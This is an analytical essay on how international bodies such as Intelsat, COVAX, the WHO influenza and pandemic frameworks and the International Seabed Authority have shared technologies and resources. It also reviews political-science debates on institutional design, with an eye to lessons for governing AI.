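Developing countries have long complained that they accepted firm obligations under the NPT in return for help that is small and voluntary. The funding figures support this complaint, since 50 members paid nothing in 2024 without breaking any rule. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* argues that governments concerned about proliferation have overemphasised the agency's security work, and that some governments in the global South have distanced themselves from the agency because they don't see how it could help them.

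Supplier governments answer that the non-proliferation rules make sharing possible. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), a speech given in Vienna by a US assistant secretary of state, presented technical cooperation as a benefit that developing countries get from those rules. Suppliers also point to their contributions outside the fund, such as the $50 million over five years that the United States promised in 2010 for extra IAEA projects. These contributions are useful, but they let donors choose which projects to support.

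The suppliers' answer is persuasive for reactors and fuel, which few governments would sell to a country that refused inspection, but much less so for radiotherapy machines, crop breeding and fly control, which are unlikely to help anyone build a bomb. The main limit on those is how much members are willing to pay.

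## What have other bodies built to share a technology achieved?

The IAEA had to combine sharing with inspection. Governments have created other arrangements mainly to share something, and these show more clearly what a sharing rule can do. *International AI Institutions*, which reviews 49 proposals for new AI organisations, lists the distribution of benefits or access as one of seven models they might follow. Intelsat's members jointly owned communication satellites, and COVAX bought COVID-19 vaccines in bulk. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers companies virus samples in return for vaccines and money. The International Seabed Authority is supposed to collect royalties from mining and divide them among countries.

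### Intelsat's jointly owned satellites

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European countries agreed to build a single satellite system for the world's telephone calls and television. The treaty promised all states access without discrimination. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government backed the system partly to win a quick victory in the space race and gain more influence in developing countries. The government also expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private system if nobody else acted, and to serve mainly the profitable routes between America and Europe.

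AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites. Because these move across the sky, a system needs many of them, and its ground stations need expensive equipment to follow them. The US government pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can work with cheaper stations. A poor country with few calls to make could hardly have justified an expensive station, so the choice of satellite may have helped such countries as much as the promise of equal access did.

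Each member paid a share, or quota, of the estimated $200 million cost and owned the same share of the satellites. The quota was $122 million for the American member, COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, and $700,000 for Ireland. Members then paid for the capacity they used, at a rate that covered running costs and a return on capital. They received that return in proportion to their quotas. A country could also use the system without investing in it.

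Quotas determined votes as well. The negotiators based them on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%. Newcomers could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6% (83% of 61.0%). Forethought puts the starting share at 60.1% and the minimum at 50.5%, but the quotas in the treaty add up to 100% only if the American share is 61.0%.

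Routine business needed only a simple majority, which the United States held alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the price of using the system, a proposal needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 more. For some of these, the 12.5 fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

If COMSAT asked the governing committee to approve a $10 million contract for the first global satellites, approval under the original quotas would require 73.5 votes at first and 69.5 after 60 days.

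| Members in favour | Votes | At first | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could delay the contract for two months, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. The United States could block anything. Small countries had little say, because a seat on the committee required a quota of 1.5%, which Spain and Portugal could only just reach by combining theirs. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

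Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought attributes the speed partly to the small number of negotiators. The US had kept the talks away from the UN because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. It also won favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later. Under the renegotiated agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could hold more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had to hand over management by 1979, and each country got one vote in a new assembly. The American negotiators had expected to lose control as other countries' technology improved, so they chose to use it early, while the main technical decisions were still open.

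Poorer countries probably gained access to satellite communications sooner than they would have under a private system. Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen had all joined Intelsat by the end of 1965. With one ground station, a country could reach many others directly instead of sending its calls through a former colonial power's cables. The annual charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s, although much of that fall was due to better satellites.

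Equal pricing gave poorer countries a further advantage. Suppose 90 circuits on a busy Atlantic route cost $2,000 each to provide, while ten circuits to a small country cost $10,000 each. The total is $280,000, so a single price of $2,800 per circuit covers it. The small country saves $7,200 per circuit, and Atlantic users pay $800 more for each of theirs than it costs to provide.

A rival that serves only the Atlantic can then charge $2,500 and still make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price everywhere, as its rules required, it loses $30,000 on the 100 circuits, and its rich owners bear most of the loss. Something like this happened from the 1970s onwards, as domestic and regional satellites and finally fibre-optic cables took business from Intelsat. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and the equal-pricing rule extended the cuts to poorer ones. Rich members lost interest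 in the arrangement, especially once the Cold War had ended and the United States had less reason to pay for influence. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, though a small treaty organisation remained to check that the company kept serving countries that depended on it.

Intelsat had an easier task than most sharing schemes, because a satellite that already covers a region can serve one more country at little extra cost. In case capacity ran short, the treaty directed the committee to give "due consideration" to members' quotas when allotting it, so large investors would have had the stronger claim. But each generation of satellites carried far more calls than the last, and members seldom had to fight over capacity.

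### COVAX and the shortage of vaccines

COVAX started in 2020, before anyone knew which COVID-19 vaccines would work. WHO, Gavi (an alliance that buys vaccines) and CEPI (a fund for vaccine research) led it. They planned to order several candidates for many countries and then divide the successful ones by population. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for 92 poorer economies. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect roughly the most vulnerable fifth of each country's people.

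Pooling insured countries against ordering only candidates that failed. If each candidate has a 20% chance of success, a country that orders one has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. A pool that orders ten has only about an 11% chance of that, provided the candidates succeed or fail independently. This protection was valuable to a country that could afford only one contract. It was worth much less to the United States and Britain, which could each afford to order half a dozen candidates and did so.

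COVAX eventually came close to its target number, but about two years late.

| Date | Doses delivered so far |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 38 million |
| Early September 2021 | About 240 million |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion |

The delay began because COVAX had to raise money from donors before it could sign contracts, while rich governments had been signing them since the spring of 2020 with public funds they already had. By the end of that year COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer economies, but other buyers were well ahead of it in the queue, and some had ordered far more than they needed. Canada had options on enough vaccine to cover its population several times over, and still took doses from COVAX in early 2021.

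Export bans then cut off much of what COVAX had managed to order. Its largest early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as a deadly wave of infections spread through India, the government halted most exports. COVAX received no more vaccine from the institute until November. Its contract with the company gave it no way to make the Indian government release the doses. The United States also kept most of its early production at home, and the European Union required exporters to get permission.

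COVAX relied on so few factories that one government's decision could badly disrupt its supply. The Medicines Patent Pool had licensed many firms to make HIV drugs, but COVAX bought finished doses and did little to add new manufacturers. When supplies from India stopped, it turned to donations from rich countries with doses to spare. Many of these arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

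The benefits were still large. Gavi credits COVAX with helping to avert about 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies it served. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines of all kinds averted 7.4 million deaths in those economies during the first year of vaccination. Much of that total was not due to COVAX, because the group included India, which vaccinated most of its people with doses it had made and bought itself. Some other countries would also have found vaccines elsewhere without COVAX, so the 2.7 million figure is better read as the deaths averted by the doses COVAX supplied than as the difference its existence made.

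Using a model, Watson and colleagues also estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached COVAX's goal of 20% coverage by the end of 2021. With WHO's goal of 40%, the number would have been about 600,000.

Another team, led by Sam Moore at the University of Warwick, estimated that about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if countries had shared all vaccines according to need. The team put the figure at 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept restrictions on social contact for longer while they waited for their doses. These models assume that clinics in poor countries could have given the extra doses promptly, which would have been difficult in some places. But even if half the doses had gone to waste, fairer supply would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of people.

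### Virus samples in return for vaccines

WHO had faced a similar dispute over influenza more than a decade earlier. Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent WHO samples of flu viruses, which manufacturers use to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had the most deaths from H5N1 bird flu, announced that it had stopped sending samples. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and doubted that Indonesians could afford it.

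The 2009 swine flu pandemic gave other countries reason to share that worry. Rich governments had reserved most of the vaccine in advance. WHO arranged donations and delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which treats access to samples and the sharing of benefits as equally important. Laboratories send WHO's network viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a manufacturer that wants them must sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of what the network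 cost to run when the framework began.

Manufacturers have to supply the donated and reserved doses in "real time", as they produce them. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a week and its home government has ordered 200 million. If WHO has to wait for the factory to fill that order, it gets nothing for 20 weeks. Under a 10% real-time commitment, it gets a million doses every week from the start. In 2009 and again in 2021, poorer countries suffered more from the wait than from the eventual size of their share.

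WHO estimates that the contracts cover more than 400 million doses of vaccine for a future pandemic. The companies' annual payments have also helped developing countries run laboratories and track outbreaks. This funding is an achievement because it arrives every year without a new appeal to donors. The promise of vaccines is harder to assess because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2009. The contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where they operate, so an export ban could stop deliveries, as India's did.

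The framework also has a gap that has grown as technology has advanced, because its obligations apply only to companies that receive physical samples. A company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can send by email. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample.

### The unfinished bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

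After COVAX's difficulties, many governments wanted to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases and to genetic data. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and stayed away from the final rounds of talks. According to Governing Pandemics (2025), a research project in Geneva, some observers thought the United States' absence may have made the remaining delegates more constructive.

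Under WHO's pandemic agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. But negotiators have not finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is meant to contain the working rules. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* points out that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

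The main dispute is over who must sign a contract, and when. Developing countries want anyone who uses the shared samples or data to register and accept standard, enforceable terms. Rich countries have pressed for rapid sharing, in some proposals with anonymous access, and have resisted compulsory contracts. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, nobody can later prove that it used the data to make a vaccine, so nobody can hold it to a promise to share the doses.

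Rich countries have a fair point about speed, since Celera's restrictions on its gene sequences held back later research. A simple registration form would burden scientists much less than Celera's terms did. But a contract that left them unsure of their obligations during an outbreak might also slow research, and the delay could cause deaths in poor countries as well as rich ones.

In July 2026 negotiators had two detailed proposals for sharing pathogens, which Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, describes as largely opposed. African countries supported a "federated" model, and the European Union and its allies supported a "hybrid" one. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences and legally binding contracts.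 They differ on where countries would keep samples and data, how existing sequences would fit in, and when a user would owe something in return.

On 22 May 2026, after missing their deadline, WHO's members gave the negotiators another year and told them to develop legally binding contracts between WHO and manufacturers. They did not settle whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest company by company. More than 80 states, many of them African, had proposed draft contracts in December 2025. Putting full contracts in the annex would spare WHO from bargaining alone with large companies and let every country see the terms in advance. Minimum terms would be quicker to agree on and easier to adapt to different products.

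At the next round in September, almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening called for binding contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates were also still discussing the more basic questions of which pathogens the annex should cover and whether it should leave out influenza. It describes a calm mood and views moving closer, but no consensus. On 13 November 2026, the members said again that they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

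Developing countries have less to bargain with over a new disease than they had over influenza. Flu viruses change constantly, so manufacturers need new samples every year and have a lasting reason to cooperate with the network that shares them. With a new disease, companies need nothing until an outbreak begins, and then a single published genetic sequence may be enough for all of them. If countries want a promise in return for their data, they have to get it before the outbreak, when companies and rich governments feel the least urgency.

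### The International Seabed Authority and minerals that belong to no state

Potato-sized rocks called nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are "the common heritage of mankind". The convention took effect in 1994 and created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in Jamaica to license mining and share the proceeds, with particular attention to developing countries.

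The original plan, set out in the 1982 convention, was more ambitious. It provided for an international mining company, the Enterprise, and obliged private miners to sell it their technology on fair terms. The United States and other industrial countries objected. A 1994 agreement dropped that obligation and postponed the Enterprise, and most of the objectors then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

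One clever rule that survived covers companies from rich countries that apply to explore for nodules. Such a company usually has to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA then chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or the Enterprise. The company has a strong incentive to divide the area fairly because it does not know which part it will keep. It also pays for the survey, so a developing country receives a site that the company has already explored.

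Using the reserved areas still required ships, equipment and money that few developing countries had, so Nauru and Tonga sponsored subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to explore there. The two countries can expect fees and some influence, but the company provides the capital and would take most of the profit. The reservation rule gave developing countries control over access to the sites but could not give them a seabed mining industry of their own.

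The ISA has distributed no income from mining, because nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially. Its members have also not agreed on royalties or a formula for sharing them. Under one of the main options, which MIT researchers modelled for the ISA, companies would pay 2% of the metal's value in the first years of production and 6% later. Other drafts have higher rates that rise with metal prices.

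Even successful mining might give each country little. Suppose one mine produces metal worth $1 billion a year. A 2% royalty would raise $20 million, from which the ISA would first pay its running costs. If those were $10 million, the remaining $10 million would come to about $58,000 for each of its 172 members. With a 6% royalty, each would get about $291,000. A formula that favoured poorer countries would give them more, and several mines would raise the total. African governments have complained that the proposed rates are too low to compensate for damage to common property or for competition with their own mines. ISA members have also discussed putting the money into a common fund for ocean research and training, which may do more good than small payments to each country.

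The ISA has shared some knowledge in the meantime. Companies with exploration contracts must train people from developing countries, and they submit environmental data to the ISA. There are 31 exploration contracts with 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

Mining itself needs a further set of rules, which members have discussed for more than a decade. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the ISA two years to complete them, but the ISA missed the July 2023 deadline. Its 36-member Council must adopt the rules by consensus, so a single member can hold them up. In July 2026 the Council delayed them again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The full membership ended its session without agreement a few days later.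 dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that more than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the effects on marine life.

Those states would not regard the delay as a failure, because the ISA also has a duty to protect the ocean. Weak demand and difficult engineering probably held back mining for most of the ISA's history anyway. But the lack of rules gave companies that wanted to start mining a reason to look elsewhere.

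In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that a 1980 US law treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and lets the government license its own citizens to do it. Most other states reject this and say that nobody may take the minerals outside the ISA's system. A company that mined under a US permit would owe the ISA no royalty under American law, so the countries meant to share the income could get nothing.

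The Metals Company applied within days of the order. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, its application grew from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, an area about the size of Lithuania. The company announced that the US ocean agency, NOAA, expects to decide on the application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other firms have followed, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which passed an early stage of the US process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

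The ISA has struggled to respond. It opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, and The Metals Company's subsidiaries took it to court. In July 2026 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the ISA to tell the subsidiaries clearly what they had to answer and give them time to respond. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents this as a victory for the rule of law, but the orders are provisional and do not decide whether the subsidiaries broke any rule. That month the ISA's Council also extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's exploration contract. Greenpeace called this a reward for a company openly trying to avoid the ISA's control (Ekolist.cz, *Greenpeace*).

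The company can therefore stay in the international system while it seeks a permit outside it. Cancelling its contracts would have shown that leaving had consequences, but would also have removed one of the company's few remaining reasons to cooperate and possibly led to another lawsuit. ISA members have one stronger option. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals acquired outside its rules, so they could refuse to process or buy the metal. This would hurt the company only if the countries with the main refineries and markets took part. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) warns that companies mining under US authority face mounting legal risks, which may put off some investors even if no government acts.

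### Which promises survived a shortage?

A promise to share is easy to keep while there is enough for everyone. COVAX faced the hardest test, because every government wanted the same doses in the same months and a few governments controlled the factories. Intelsat's members already owned the satellites when demand grew, and nobody had to give up a call so that a poorer country could make one. The influenza contracts fall between these cases because they fix each side's share in advance, as Intelsat's quotas did, but the vaccine will come from factories in countries whose governments may want all of it.

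The seabed has plenty of nodules, but few companies are able to mine them. One such company with a government's backing can put the whole sharing arrangement at risk.

| | Who paid | Who decided | What was there to share | Did the rule hold when supply was short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to quotas, and users | Members, with votes by quota and a US veto until 1973 | Satellite capacity at equal prices, ownership and inventions | Little tested, because capacity grew quickly. Competition later ended joint ownership |
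| COVAX | Donors for 92 poorer economies, and richer members for themselves | Gavi, CEPI and WHO, but governments controlled exports | Vaccine doses, at first by population | No. Rich buyers went first and export bans stopped deliveries |
| Influenza framework | Manufacturers, about $28 million a year | WHO's members set the rules, and companies choose from a list of commitments | Virus samples, money and a claim on future vaccines | Not yet tested. The annual payments have continued |
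| Pandemic Agreement | Mainly manufacturers, on terms still under negotiation | WHO's members | Samples, genetic data and up to 20% of production | Not in force |
| International Seabed Authority | Mining companies, through fees now and royalties later | A 36-member Council, by consensus on mining rules | Reserved sites, training and data, but no mining income so far | No mining yet. The United States is preparing to license it outside the system |

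## Can institutions be designed on purpose, or do they follow power?

Intelsat weighted its members' votes, the International Seabed Authority needs consensus to adopt mining rules, and the IAEA's Board settles most questions by simple majority. Political scientists disagree about why international bodies differ so much. Some think governments choose rules that fit the problem they face. Others think the rules mainly reflect what the strongest governments wanted, or that founders rarely get what they intended. Careful plans for an AI body matter much more if the first group is right.

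### Fitting the rules to the problem

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) sets out the best-known version of this idea, the theory of rational design. It assumes that states pursue their own interests, dislike risk and find international bodies costly to run. States will therefore accept a rule only if it helps them overcome an obstacle to cooperation, such as the temptation to cheat or a disagreement over how to divide the gains. The theory covers five features of an institution.

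| Feature | What the founders decide | Contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who can join | The UN is open to almost every state, but the G7 admits only rich ones |
| Scope | Which issues the rules cover | The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most trade, but a 1965 deal between the United States and Canada covered only the car trade |
| Centralisation | Which tasks a central body performs | The International Monetary Fund collects data and negotiates policies with governments, but the Asia-Pacific forum APEC does little more than organise meetings and collate information |
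| Control | How members take decisions | Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the largest economies have more votes at the World Bank |
| Flexibility | How the rules cope with change | WTO members can alter their obligations in unusual circumstances, but the Outer Space Treaty consists of rigid promises |

Koremenos and colleagues made 16 predictions about these features, including that states would keep membership smaller when members had stronger reasons to cheat. Punishing a cheater often means suspending cooperation, so if one of three members breaks the rules, the two honest ones may have to stop cooperating with each other too. A small group can also keep its benefits from outsiders, which gives states a reason to join and follow the rules.

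Another prediction was that states would make agreements more flexible when they were less sure of the consequences. Suppose a country gains 4 a year from a treaty on a new technology for five years, and after that is equally likely to gain 6 a year or lose 12. Over ten years, the treaty is worth 20 for the first half and an average of −15 for the second, or 5 in total. If the treaty expires after five years and the country renews it only if it would gain from doing so, the treaty is worth an average of 20 plus half of 30, or 35, minus the cost of new talks. If everyone knew from the start that the later gain would be 6, an expiry date would add only the cost of the talks.

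### How the predictions fared

Other scholars checked the predictions in eight studies, on subjects including aviation, trade, the treatment of prisoners of war and NATO enlargement. Koremenos and colleagues reported the results in *Rational Design* (2001). The membership prediction failed in all three studies that examined it. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany is useless to the Dutch, even if Germany is tempted to cheat. States also rarely expel one another from international bodies, so the threat of exclusion has little force.

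The prediction about flexibility held in all five studies that examined it. In post-war European trade and in aviation, for example, governments wrote rules that let them adjust to economic shocks without dismantling the whole arrangement.

Across all the predictions, 25 of 37 results were clearly favourable and four were clearly unfavourable. This is a good score, but the contributors chose which predictions to examine, and the cases were not a random sample. Koremenos later addressed this sampling problem by drawing a random sample of treaties registered with the UN. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones have a fixed duration. Her statistical test in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states use fixed terms more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to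 risk, and less when fixed terms are more burdensome.

This is fairly strong evidence that governments think about the details of treaties. It doesn't show that the treaties worked, because a clause can suit a problem and still fail to solve it. The tests may also miss other influences on design. *Design in Context* (Copelovitch and Putnam, 2014) points out that they leave out earlier agreements between the same partners. Two governments that already trust each other's courts, for instance, may see no need for a new way to settle disputes. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers rational design a weak and incomplete explanation of informal bodies.

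Alexander Wendt doubts that anyone can properly test the theory in this form. The project's organisers had compared their predictions only with the evidence, and Wendt's response, *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), argues that they also needed to compare them with rival explanations. For instance, states might write firm human-rights rules because they think such rules are right rather than because the rules solve a cooperation problem. Wendt noted that no human-rights treaty makes an exception for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues answered that, in a sample of 149 agreements, 24% of those on human rights had escape clauses, compared with 5.4% of economic ones.

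That answer deals well with the example but less well with the general objection. After the membership prediction failed, Koremenos and colleagues suggested that membership rules serve other rational purposes, such as showing which states are trustworthy, though they acknowledged the danger of changing a theory to fit the results. A specific prediction can clearly fail, as this one did, but the broader claim that states design institutions rationally is very hard to refute because almost any rule solves some problem for somebody.

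Wendt also objected that the theory treats uncertainty as a set of known outcomes with known odds, as in the treaty example above. Governments facing a new technology may be unable even to list the outcomes. Koremenos and colleagues accept this, but reply that states seldom build extensive institutions when they understand so little. They note that climate negotiators spent the first years of talks reaching a shared understanding of the problem.

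### The case that power decides

Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), argues that institutions reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. In his view, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO was just the American side of that balance. Evidence that states cooperate within an institution therefore proves little about its effect unless we know whether they would have cooperated without it.

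He adds that states worry about who gains more. If a deal to share technology brings one country a gain of 10 and its rival a gain of 15, both are better off, but the first country may still refuse because the rival could turn its larger gain into weapons. This concern is strongest for dual-use technology, and it could rule out designs that look fair and efficient on paper.

Rational-design theory predicts that states that contribute more will demand more control, which fits Intelsat's weighted votes. But only one of the eight studies tested that prediction, and the support was weak. That study examined the European Payments Union, which helped European countries trade with one another after the Second World War. The United States provided the hard currency and obtained majority voting on the managing board, but the Europeans limited the board's authority and kept a veto over its decisions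 in another organisation. Koremenos and colleagues concluded that their approach needed a fuller account of power.

Keohane and Martin, in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), ask why governments invest so much in institutions that supposedly make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation, which they find hard to accept, is that American policymakers dislike his way of thinking. Ruggie (1995) replies that American officials after World War II wanted not only power but also particular institutions, including the UN and NATO, and had to overcome realist opponents at home. Leaders can be wrong about what works, so their efforts don't prove that institutions matter, but Ruggie's history does show that a strong state's power alone does not determine which rules it will want.

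Rules that stay the same while power shifts are better evidence against Mearsheimer. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany became major economic powers but have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A realist could answer that the seats matter less than they seem to, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval.

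Patents give some support to both sides. The UN already had an agency for intellectual property, but the countries that produce most patents moved the subject to the WTO because it had better means of enforcement. Power clearly decided where the rules would be made. The rules then had a real effect. India, whose firms had made cheap copies of HIV drugs, began to grant patents on medicines in 2005 to meet its WTO obligations. The United States might have got the same result by threatening countries one at a time, but probably more slowly and less completely. Strong states can therefore use an institution to get what they could not easily get through power alone.

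### Short horizons and unplanned effects

Even powerful founders may not get what they want. Pierson's *The Limits of Design* (2000) criticises the habit of explaining an institution by its effects. If a rule now helps exporters, for example, people may assume that the founders adopted it for that purpose. Pierson thinks such explanations are plausible only when the founders worked under favourable conditions, or when learning or competition later removes bad designs.

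Founders often lack those conditions. Politicians want results before the next election and care less about effects that come after they leave office. They may copy a rule because it looks respectable or makes a symbolic point. They also can't foresee how one rule will interact with many others. Competition corrects fewer mistakes among international bodies than among firms, because a poorly designed body rarely faces a rival that could replace it.

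In *The Path to European Integration* (1994), Pierson argues that governments had limited control over how Europe's common institutions developed because they were preoccupied with short-term concerns. Equal pay shows how this can happen. France already had equal-pay laws in the 1950s and feared that its textile firms would lose business to countries where women earned less, so it insisted on an equal-pay article in the 1957 Treaty of Rome. The article had little effect for years, but in 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Belgian flight attendant Gabrielle Defrenne, that workers could rely on it in national courts. It became a foundation of European law on sex discrimination.

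Officials are another source of unplanned results. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson finds that staff of existing international organisations often help to design new ones. They know the procedures, write drafts and can find allies among governments and campaigners. Bodies designed with their help tend to give member states fewer means of control, such as vetoes. Some governments may have involved officials because they already wanted a more independent body, so the officials may not account for all of the difference. But her findings challenge both Mearsheimer and the theory of rational design, which assume that states write the rules.

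### How many international bodies survive?

If states built institutions only to solve problems, they would close the ones that stopped solving them. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. External shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause, and young organisations with few members were at greater risk. Some of these cases fit Mearsheimer's view closely. For example, the Warsaw Pact did not outlast the Soviet power behind it.

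Others survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that only about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied were active. Roughly 10% were dead, and she calls the other 38% zombies because they still exist but make little progress towards their goals. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union, founded by five North African states in 1989, kept a secretariat in Morocco, but its leaders held no summit in the 30 years after 1994.

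Zombies fit Pierson's account best. Closing an organisation takes effort and may offend a neighbour, while keeping a small office open costs little. Gray also found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff had more autonomy and worked in cities where skilled people wanted to live. Able staff may leave an organisation that is already failing, which would explain part of the link. This doubt applies less to the location of the headquarters, because founders usually choose it at the start, and it is a small decision that designers can control.

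### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that affects any attempt to govern a new technology. Early on, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms, jobs and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some scientists warned of the danger almost at once, but convincing evidence that low levels of lead harmed children came decades later. By then carmakers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refineries had been built to supply it. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. The early warnings also show that the dilemma is partly political, since governments can ignore risks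 they have heard about.

Shocks may briefly make large changes possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several argue that a transformative technology can make governments briefly willing to take ambitious proposals seriously. Their main example is 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led governments to consider ideas, such as the Baruch Plan, that would normally have seemed naive.

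There is little evidence for such windows. Historians identify them in hindsight, and the nuclear one ended without an agreement. The Second World War led to the UN and the International Monetary Fund, but a world war is a much larger shock than an invention. It is therefore much safer to claim that shocks get radical plans considered than that they get them adopted.

A shock early in a technology's life also comes when governments know least about what they are regulating, which is the first side of Collingridge's dilemma. Later shocks may be more useful. States gave IAEA inspectors more authority after discovering Iraq's secret programme, when they knew exactly what the old rules had missed. Hatz also describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and saw a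 common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. On this view, a shared interest mattered more than an early start. But waiting for a shared interest is dangerous if the harm may be irreversible, and competition between states may remove some options in the meantime.

### Rules that expect to be changed

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can easily correct. Treaty-makers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if governments later fail to agree.

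If an agreement sets a review date, its existing rules continue unless members agree to change them. Governments must meet and consider new evidence without putting the whole agreement at risk, but they can easily do nothing. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and those in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

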